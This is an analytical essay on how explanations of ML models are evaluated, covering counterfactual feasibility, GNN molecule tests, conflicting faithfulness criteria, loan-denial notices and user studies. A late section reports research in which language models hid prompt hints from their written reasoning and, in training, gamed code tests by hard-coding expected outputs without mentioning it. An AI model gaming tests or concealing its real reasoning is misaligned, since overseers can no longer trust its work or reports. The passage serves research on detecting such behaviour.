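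A counterfactual can lie in a dense region of the data and still recommend a change that a person can't make. If many of a bank's customers are 25, then "be 25" leads to a dense region, but a 40-year-old can't follow that advice. A causal rule that age can't decrease would exclude it, but only if someone has specified that rule.

Amgoud and Cooper point out that an explainer may also have no counterfactual to return if it can only use features that the person is able to change. If a bank denied someone purely because of her age, the right answer would be that she has no recourse.

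A person who follows feasible advice may still not get the result. Someone who aims to earn $5,000 more might manage only $4,900, and a counterfactual right at the model's threshold would then fail. Kinjo measures the probability that a counterfactual still works after a small random error. An applicant may also spend two years doing what the bank recommended and still be denied because the bank has retrained its model. Ferrario and Loi call this an "unfortunate counterfactual event". Wachter and colleagues had suggested that the bank could commit by contract to granting the loan if the applicant met the terms within a set period. Ferrario and Loi propose that when banks retrain their models, they also use the counterfactuals they have already issued.

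### How CEL measures counterfactuals

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets of tables, with the same data splits and models for every method. They scored four properties:

- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the wanted class. When the model predicts a number, it is the average error relative to a target value.
- Proximity is the distance between the original and the counterfactual, which combines differences in numerical features with a count of changed categories.
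- Sparsity is the fraction of features that change.
- Plausibility is the log-density of the counterfactual, estimated by a generative model trained on the data.

No method was best on every measure. Among methods that explain one input at a time, PPCEF and CCHVAE nearly always reached the target class and did well on plausibility. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but they tended to lie in less dense regions. DiCE changed the fewest features. AReS, which searches for recourse rules for a whole dataset, reached the target class in only 17% of cases on a dataset of adults' incomes.

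The plausibility scores may favour PPCEF, because it generates its counterfactuals with a density model and CEL also scores them with a density model. Keane and colleagues warned about this kind of circularity in 2021, when they found that computational tests of plausibility often mirror the definition a method was built on. Only 21% of the 100 methods they surveyed had been tested with users.

CEL handles actionability through settings that specify which features can change and within what limits, rather than as one of the four scored properties. A counterfactual with a high plausibility score therefore resembles the data, but a particular applicant may not be able to reach it.

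### Connected molecules

Kosan and colleagues tested feasibility by checking whether counterfactual molecules are connected, meaning that a path of bonds leads from any atom to any other. Most real molecules are connected, so if the counterfactuals were as realistic as the original molecules, they should be connected about as often. The table compares the expected number of connected counterfactuals with the number observed. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

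| Dataset | RCExplainer: expected / observed | p-value | CF²: expected / observed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 233.05 / 70 | < 0.00001 | 206.65 / 0 | < 0.00001 |
| AIDS | 17.6 / 8 | < 0.00001 | 1.76 / 0 | 0.0001 |
| Mutag | 11 / 9 | 0.55 | 4 / 1 | 0.13 |

On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer found counterfactuals for about 260 of the test molecules. Only about 27% of these counterfactuals were connected, compared with none of CF²'s.

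The smaller datasets are harder to interpret. CF²'s result on AIDS seems to come from only two counterfactuals. A chi-squared test on two graphs gives the reported p-value of 0.0001, but the test is unreliable for such small samples. If each graph had an 88% chance of being connected, as the expected count of 1.76 out of two implies, both would be disconnected 1.4% of the time. That is still unlikely, but it is over a hundred times the reported p-value.

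On Mutag, neither deviation was statistically significant, but the reported p-values match a calculation that leaves out the disconnected graphs, which are the ones that matter for feasibility. The expected counts are whole numbers, which suggests that every original molecule was connected. If so, two of RCExplainer's 11 counterfactuals and three of CF²'s four had become disconnected.

#### How one deleted bond breaks a molecule

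RCExplainer usually deletes a single bond. If the bond is part of a ring, the atoms stay connected through the rest of the ring. Any other bond is the only link between two parts of the molecule, so deleting it separates them. For example, deleting the bond between a nitro group and a carbon ring detaches the group, and deleting the bond to a hydrogen atom isolates the atom.

A rough calculation shows how often this should happen. Molecules in Mutagenicity have 30.3 atoms and 30.8 bonds on average. It takes 29.3 bonds to connect 30.3 atoms, and each extra bond closes a ring, so the average molecule has about 1.5 rings. If the rings have six bonds each and don't share any, about nine of the 31 bonds are in rings. Deleting a bond at random would therefore leave the molecule connected a little under 30% of the time, which is close to RCExplainer's 27%.

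So the test may mostly measure the effect of deleting bonds in general, rather than anything specific to RCExplainer. An explainer that must flip the prediction by deleting one bond, and whose objective doesn't favor bonds in rings, will break most molecules. Kosan and colleagues think the problem comes from searching for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They suggest adding a term to the explainer's objective that rewards altered graphs with a high likelihood under a generative model of the domain.

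#### What connectedness doesn't test

A connected graph can still be an impossible molecule if it breaks the rules of valency. Carbon normally forms four bonds and hydrogen one. If an explainer deletes a bond in a carbon ring, the graph stays connected but two carbon atoms are each missing a bond. If it adds a second bond to a hydrogen atom, the graph also stays connected, but the hydrogen has one bond too many. Kosan and colleagues examined counterfactuals for two Mutag molecules and found that CLEAR's broke these rules for both molecules and CF²'s for one.

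A disconnected graph isn't always a mistake, because some compounds, such as salts, consist of separate ions. The expected count for RCExplainer on Mutagenicity implies that roughly one in ten of the original molecules was already disconnected.

The test may even reject the counterfactual that chemists prefer. For one of the two molecules, RCExplainer deleted a single bond, whereas CF² deleted three and removed the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's counterfactual is smaller, but the chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted preferred CF²'s. If the nitrogen and the two oxygens stay in the graph as loose atoms, CF²'s counterfactual is disconnected and fails the test. A chemist would read it as replacing the nitro group with a hydrogen atom, which turns nitrobenzene into benzene, an ordinary molecule. A better test would discard the loose atoms, fill the gaps with hydrogen and then check valency.

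### The argument that feasibility is irrelevant

Kosan and colleagues didn't test factual explainers for feasibility because they see it as a measure of how achievable a counterfactual outcome is. Factual explainers account for a prediction using the actual input, without counterfactual scenarios, so in their view measures such as sufficiency and reproducibility are relevant to these explainers, but feasibility isn't.

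The premise about achievability fits recourse but not the test that Kosan and colleagues ran. They tested for connectedness, a property of graphs that is unrelated to how hard a molecule would be for a chemist to make. A program can check it as easily for an explanation subgraph as for a counterfactual. According to Kosan and colleagues, the factual explainers PGExplainer, GEM and SubgraphX already use it as a constraint, perhaps because people find a connected fragment easier to read.

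It is true that factual explanations describe the actual input. Every bond in an explanation subgraph is a bond that the molecule has.

The argument is weak where it claims that factual explainers involve no counterfactual scenarios. This is true of the explainer's output, but sufficiency and necessity tests both run the GNN on altered graphs. Kosan and colleagues themselves call the graph left by a necessity test a counterfactual if the prediction flips.

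Deleting one bond might split a molecule in two and flip the GNN's prediction. If RCExplainer returns that deletion as a counterfactual, the connectedness test penalises it for the broken molecule. If a factual explainer selects the same bond as its explanation, the necessity test deletes the bond, gives the GNN the same broken molecule, and counts the flip in the explainer's favour, even though the GNN's response is equally hard to interpret in both cases.

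### Feasible explanations and realistic tests

Kosan and colleagues' conclusion is right about the explanation itself, because requiring a factual explanation to be a possible molecule would defeat its purpose. In a connected molecule, any fragment smaller than the whole includes at least one atom that has lost a bond. If every atom had to keep all its bonds, the only acceptable explanation would be the entire molecule.

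Requiring the explanation to be connected is less drastic, but it can still add irrelevant parts. Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" only when a molecule has two nitro groups, and a certain molecule has one at each end. The smallest sufficient explanation is the two groups. A connected explanation would also have to include the chain of bonds between them, which the GNN ignores.

Requiring factual explanations to be actionable would be worse. If a bank denied a loan because of the applicant's age, "your age" is the correct factual explanation, and it matters a great deal to anyone checking the bank for discrimination. An explainer limited to features the applicant can change would omit it. Keane and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which factual explanations that avoided sensitive features, such as race and gender, misled people into trusting a model more.

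If the question is how a GNN treats ordinary molecules, the test inputs should resemble ordinary molecules, but the explanation itself can remain a fragment.

Feasibility also affects what a guarantee means. Let F be the set of inputs that the domain allows. A set of features S guarantees the prediction for x within F if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in F that agrees with x on S

If a domain rule meant that everyone with a low income also had high debt, low income alone would guarantee a denial within F, but not across all combinations of features. The explanation should therefore specify which inputs it covers.

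#### When an expert finds the explanation meaningless

A factual explanation can consist entirely of real bonds, pass a sufficiency test and still make no sense to a chemist. Kosan and colleagues give an example for a molecule that is mutagenic because of a nitro group attached to a carbon ring. RCExplainer's explanation was very compact and did well statistically, but they judged it meaningless to a domain expert. CF²'s explanation overlapped most with the ring and the nitro group. Many explainers also selected bonds from elsewhere in the molecule.

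The expert's objection is about the explanation's meaning, not its feasibility. The explainer may still be right, because if the GNN relied on those bonds, a faithful explanation would have to show them. Kosan and colleagues call for more real datasets with known correct explanations, but a chemist's annotations can't establish what a GNN relied on.

### What 206 people thought of counterfactuals

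Some evidence suggests that people care about feasibility. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people. According to one counterfactual, a woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

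Participants rated their overall satisfaction with each counterfactual and seven separate qualities. Feasibility meant that the changes were realistic and that someone could carry them out. Trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the promised outcome. Domnich and colleagues excluded ten people who failed several quality checks, which left 5,880 sets of ratings. They then fitted a linear model that predicted satisfaction from the seven qualities:

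| Quality | Change in satisfaction per extra point |
|---|---|
| Trust | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together, the qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the figure fell to 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor. The main result held when Domnich and colleagues trained the model on some counterfactuals and tested it on others.

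The same people rated every quality, and their ratings of feasibility, trust and consistency were closely related. Some participants may have formed a general impression of a counterfactual and given it similar marks for everything, so making a counterfactual more feasible might not raise satisfaction by a third of a point. The study also measured what participants believed instead of accuracy, so a counterfactual could score highly for trust even if the model would still reject someone who made the suggested changes.

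More importantly, participants in the study didn't rate any factual explanations. The results support making counterfactuals feasible, at least for people who want advice they can follow, but they don't show whether a chemist would prefer a fragment that could exist as a molecule. Participants' backgrounds also seem to matter, because rating patterns differed between people with and without medical or machine-learning experience.

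### What each criterion means for the two kinds of explanation

The same word can stand for quite different demands, depending on the kind of explanation:

| Criterion | Factual explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The selected parts alone should keep the prediction, so a high score is good | The altered input should not keep the prediction, so a low score is good and validity is high |
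| Necessity | Removing the selected parts should change the prediction | No smaller set of the same changes should be enough |
| Reproducibility | A model retrained on the selected parts should stay accurate, and one retrained on the rest should not | The GNN benchmark has no equivalent test |
| Stability | Repeated runs should select similar parts | Repeated runs should make similar changes, which a comparison of whole altered graphs can't show reliably |
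| Size or sparsity | The explanation should select few parts | The explanation should change few features |
| Proximity | Doesn't apply, because the explanation changes nothing | The altered input should be close to the original |
| Plausibility | Applies to the test inputs if the claim is about ordinary cases | Applies to the altered input itself |
| Domain rules, such as valency | The selected parts may break them, but realistic test inputs should not | The altered input should obey them |
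| Actionability | Shouldn't apply, because a feature that nobody can change may be the real reason | Needed when the person wants recourse |
| Causal consistency | Can limit which inputs a guarantee has to cover | The changes should be possible together |

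## When the criteria disagree, and how to choose

Since the criteria test different things, an explanation can easily do well on one and badly on another. Opposite results are more awkward when researchers use both criteria to measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study this problem for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the criteria rank in opposite orders. The choice between such criteria therefore partly determines which explanation is ranked higher.

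### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features. The model's score for its original class is 20 with all four present, and dividing each score by 20 turns it into a probability. The table compares three explanations, each made up of two features. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure how far the probability falls from its original value of 1.

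| Explanation | Probability with only these features | Probability without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| {2, 3} | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| {3, 4} | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The feature set {2, 3} scores better than {3, 4} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. This happens even though the model is well-behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

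A variation on the loan model shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the bank denies anyone who has both low income and high debt (A and B), or both a recent default and a rented home (C and D). For an applicant with all four features, {A, B} is enough for a denial, but removing it doesn't change the decision because {C, D} is also enough. {A, C} isn't enough for a denial, but removing it gets her the loan because neither pair is then complete. {A, B} therefore ranks above {A, C} on sufficiency and below it on comprehensiveness.

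A third criterion, infidelity, conflicts with both. It applies to explainers that return a score for every feature, and measures how well those scores predict the change in the model's output when the input changes. In the four-feature example, each change removes one feature. Removing features 1 to 4 separately lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so an explainer that returns exactly these numbers has a perfect infidelity of 0. But its top two features, {1, 2}, are the worst explanation in the table on both other criteria, because feature 1 has a large effect when all the other features are present but very little when only feature 2 is.

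The definition requires only one such case, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice. Some evidence suggests they aren't rare. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites the M4 benchmark, in which widely used faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly and could rank explainers in contradictory orders.

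### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To find out where the criteria differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score for its original output. The formula has three parts that an evaluator has to choose:

- The comparisons, ν, determine which altered inputs x′ the model receives.
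- The assessment, ℓ, determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation, 𝒜, determines how to combine the assessments into one number.

They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and check that each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does. Five of them are:

| Criterion | Altered input x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
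|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the explanation | s(x′) − s(x) | Mean (of one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything but the explanation | s(x) − s(x′) | Mean (of one comparison) |
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | −(actual fall − predicted fall)² | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with n random features replaced | The actual fall, paired with the sum of those features' scores | Correlation |
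| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The input with noise in the low-ranked features | −\|s(x) − s(x′)\| | Mean |

The same form helps to sort out the many versions of sufficiency. A test that deletes all of a molecule's bonds outside the explanation and one that deletes two of them at random differ only in their comparisons. Requiring every completion to keep the prediction and requiring most of them to do so can involve the same comparisons and assessment, but they differ in aggregation, since the first depends on the worst case and the second on the average.

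Shanklin and colleagues exclude tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, from the form, so Reproducibility+ and Reproducibility− don't fit it either. Stability doesn't fit because it compares two explanations with each other.

### Unreliable metrics or an incomplete definition

Two criteria might disagree because they are based on rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they fill in the details of the same idea differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreements they studied are mainly about the details, and call faithfulness "incompletely specified".

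Their main argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't. "Low income and high debt" could mean that these two features are enough for a denial, or that the denial depends on them. Feature scores are just as ambiguous. A score of 0.6 could predict how far the output will fall without the feature, or it could mean only that the feature ranks first. Which claim the explanation makes depends on what someone will use it for, not on the requirement that it be faithful.

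Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who found that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for GNNs.

Each view fits some of the evidence. The disagreement over {A, B} and {A, C} doesn't show that either criterion is flawed, because one explanation is enough for a denial and the denial depends on the other. But a score can also be wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the researchers had already decided what a good explanation was, and ordinary fidelity rated random explainers above correct ones. To tell the two situations apart, an evaluator can state the claim first and then check, as in the Robust Fidelity paper, whether the score gets worse as the explanation does.

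Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. They find that all eight criteria for judging an explanation are based on the model's outputs, but their formula excludes any criterion that isn't. For the bank program that stops as soon as it finds a default, {A, B} passes every sufficiency test even though the program never reads the applicant's income or debt. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must show what the program computed will call {A, B} unfaithful, whichever comparisons, assessment and aggregation the test uses.

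### Adverse action notices

The legal duty to explain a loan denial shows how far a real setting can determine what an explanation must include. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons". The requirement dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it. According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use a particular method to choose the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars about notices for decisions made with complex algorithms, but the statute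 and the official interpretation still apply.

Congress expected the notices to reduce discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their position or correct errors in their records.

Shanklin and colleagues test these requirements against a procedure by Nair and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo, a bank that later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors using Baseline Shapley values (B-Shap), which are calculated by switching factors from the reference's values to the applicant's. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

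#### Which applicant to compare with

The reference can change the reasons. In the original loan model, where the rule is "(A and B) or C", these are the shares of the denial under three approved references for the applicant with all four features:

| Reference applicant | Low income | High debt | Recent default | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four features | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
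| High debt, renting | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low income, renting | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the borderline. A notice explains why the bank denied the loan instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more about where she fell short from a borderline case than from an outstanding one. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

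This is a good argument, but it doesn't determine what the notice should say. The other official example uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation doesn't require a borderline reference. There can also be more than one borderline reference. The last two rows of the table are equally close to the applicant, but comparing her with one gives her income as the reason, while comparing her with the other gives her debt.

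#### How to treat factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues also consider an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of her available credit together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of her credit use contained an error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

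Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one separately doesn't solve the problem:

| How the lender chooses two reasons | Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest B-Shap shares | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when corrected separately | Credit history, credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Late payments, and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

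If she had to lower her log-odds by 6 to get the loan, only the last notice would list enough reasons to change the decision. In the original loan model, no single correction changes the applicant's outcome, so ranking factors by correcting each one separately would yield no reasons.

The law doesn't specify which of these methods to use. B-Shap has the advantage that it doesn't count a joint effect twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. If the goal is to help applicants, there is more reason to choose factors whose correction would make a large difference. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and leave the choice of assessment and aggregation to future work. The phrase "actually considered" may raise a further problem. For the program that stops at a default, it seems to rule out income and debt as reasons,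 but no test of the program's outputs can check whether the program considered them.

### What people prefer

Human judgement often disagrees with the computed scores. For example, the chemists who preferred CF²'s three-bond counterfactual to RCExplainer's one-bond counterfactual chose the one with the worse score for size. Kosan and colleagues conclude that good statistics don't always match human judgement. But this example involves only one molecule, and preferring the more chemically sensible change doesn't make RCExplainer's answer wrong. It may still better show how small a change can alter the GNN's prediction.

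In a larger comparison, Liedeker and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether mushrooms are poisonous, how obese people are and whether patients have heart disease, and generated counterfactuals with a single method. An online sample of 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals. Each person saw 12 and judged the accuracy of the predicted class and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

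They compared this score with seven automated metrics, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the distance from the training data. Six had correlations with quality between -0.1 and 0.1. The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The trust score is high when a counterfactual lies much closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

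Combining the metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model. On average, every kind that gave usable results predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean. In the case they show in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

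The correlations also differed between datasets. People seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes on the mushroom data, but more comprehensive ones on the obesity data. These directions are uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, a positive correlation means that higher metric values went with *worse* ratings, and both preferences are backwards. Most of the overall correlations would be weak either way.

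The study has other weaknesses. Individual raters agreed little with one another, which limits how closely any metric could match their ratings. Within one dataset, the sample was large enough to detect only strong correlations (about 0.5 or more). All the counterfactuals were valid, so the study can't show whether people care about validity. None of the seven metrics measured whether a person could make the suggested change, although feasibility mattered a lot to Domnich and colleagues' 206 participants.

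People may also prefer explanations that match their own expectations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of an image classifier's predictions about animals. ProtoPNet, which compares images with learned examples, received 1,045 points, ahead of two other methods with 763 and 643. But people's choices were strongly related to the body parts they thought important for recognising the animal, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If the classifier had been relying on the grass behind the tiger, people might still have preferred an explanation that highlighted the stripes. User ratings are good evidence of whether an explanation is clear or useful, but they can't replace a test on the model.

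### The criteria applied to written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like an explanation of the answer, but a model can also take the answer from a hint in its prompt and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, test written reasoning against three criteria. P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer:

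- Sufficiency: C is enough to predict A, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: given C, the prompt adds almost no information about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Sufficiency is weaker here than in the tests on graphs, because Jia and colleagues measure it with a separate language model that reads C. A chain of thought that ends "so the answer is B" should pass easily, even if the first model copied B from a hint. Completeness should detect the hint.

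They measure necessity in two ways. One blocks the model's access to C while it answers and calculates how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The other measure, Grad-Nec, leaves C in place. It calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word or word fragment, and then what share of that sensitivity comes from C.

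To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult multiple-choice questions, using only cases in which adding a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Grad-Nec and the sufficiency measure also rated Qwen3-8B higher. KL-Nec wrongly rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and advise against relying on it alone.

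That may be true, but the test is weak. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would order them correctly half the time. Also, acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, not necessity. Jia and colleagues point out that the three properties are logically independent, so a model could mention every hint and still depend less on its written reasoning. KL-Nec also leaves the hint in the prompt when it blocks the reasoning. If the hint is enough to produce the answer, blocking the reasoning will change little, just as removing the default changes nothing for a loan applicant who also has low income and high debt.

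Jia and colleagues also tried to make the reasoning more faithful during training. In one experiment, they rewarded models for repairing faulty code to pass visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never mentioned the table. When the training updates came directly only from the reasoning text, the chain of thought mentioned the table much more often, but the cheating continued. The improved explanations are still useful to a developer who reads the reasoning to catch cheating.

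### Choosing criteria for a purpose

One way to avoid choosing a single criterion is to combine several. Stefanowski describes a method that collects counterfactuals from several explainers and discards any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If too many remain, the method selects the one closest to an ideal point, an imaginary explanation with the best score on each criterion.

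In the four-feature example, {2, 3} scores better than {1, 2} on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which rules out {1, 2}. The ideal point has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95. {3, 4} is 0.05 away from it and {2, 3} is 0.20 away, so {3, 4} is the better choice by this measure. Choosing the closest set doesn't require anyone to state their preferences, but it gives sufficiency and comprehensiveness equal weight. Someone who only cares about sufficiency should still choose {2, 3}.

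It is better to start from the purpose of the explanation. The table suggests criteria for four common purposes, along with the details a reader would need to interpret the results:

| Purpose | Main criteria | What the evaluation should report |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Necessity and sufficiency on the original model; stability across seeds | What replaced the removed parts; the explanation's size; the score of random explanations of that size; results for each seed |
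| Giving reasons to an applicant | Sufficiency for the reasons; validity and actionability for the advice | The reference applicant; how the lender grouped the features and treated joint effects; whether other sufficient reasons exist; the decision if she corrects everything the notice names |
| Studying the data | Reproducibility+ and Reproducibility−; accuracy on unfamiliar data | The accuracy of always predicting the largest class; results for random selections; whether the selections could give away the class; variation between training runs |
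| Auditing | Sufficiency in the worst case; necessity of sensitive features; stability | Who chose the test and when; which inputs the guarantee covers; the worst result as well as the average; every explanation found |

A developer debugging a model wants to know what the model responds to, even if it is irrelevant to the task. The horse classifier responds to the copyright tag, so a low rating from a horse expert shouldn't count against an explanation that identifies the tag. The developer can erase the tag from a picture of a horse, or paste it onto a picture of a car, and see whether the prediction changes. Retraining wouldn't test what the original model responds to, because a new model might learn to recognise the horses.

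If a new GNN trained without nitro groups is just as accurate as the original, someone studying mutagenicity learns that the rest of the molecule also carries information about the class.

An applicant needs to know both the reason for a denial and the way to reverse it, because the two can differ. If the notice to the applicant with all four features lists her default, it should also include her income and debt or indicate that there is a second reason.

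A lender that wants to look good could pick a favourable comparison rule, or try many seeds and publish the explanation that looks most innocent. The auditor should therefore fix the test before seeing any explanations and run it on the model that the lender actually uses. Averages aren't enough, because a model that ignores ethnicity for 99% of applicants could still use it against the remaining 1%. An auditor with access to the code should also check which features it reads.
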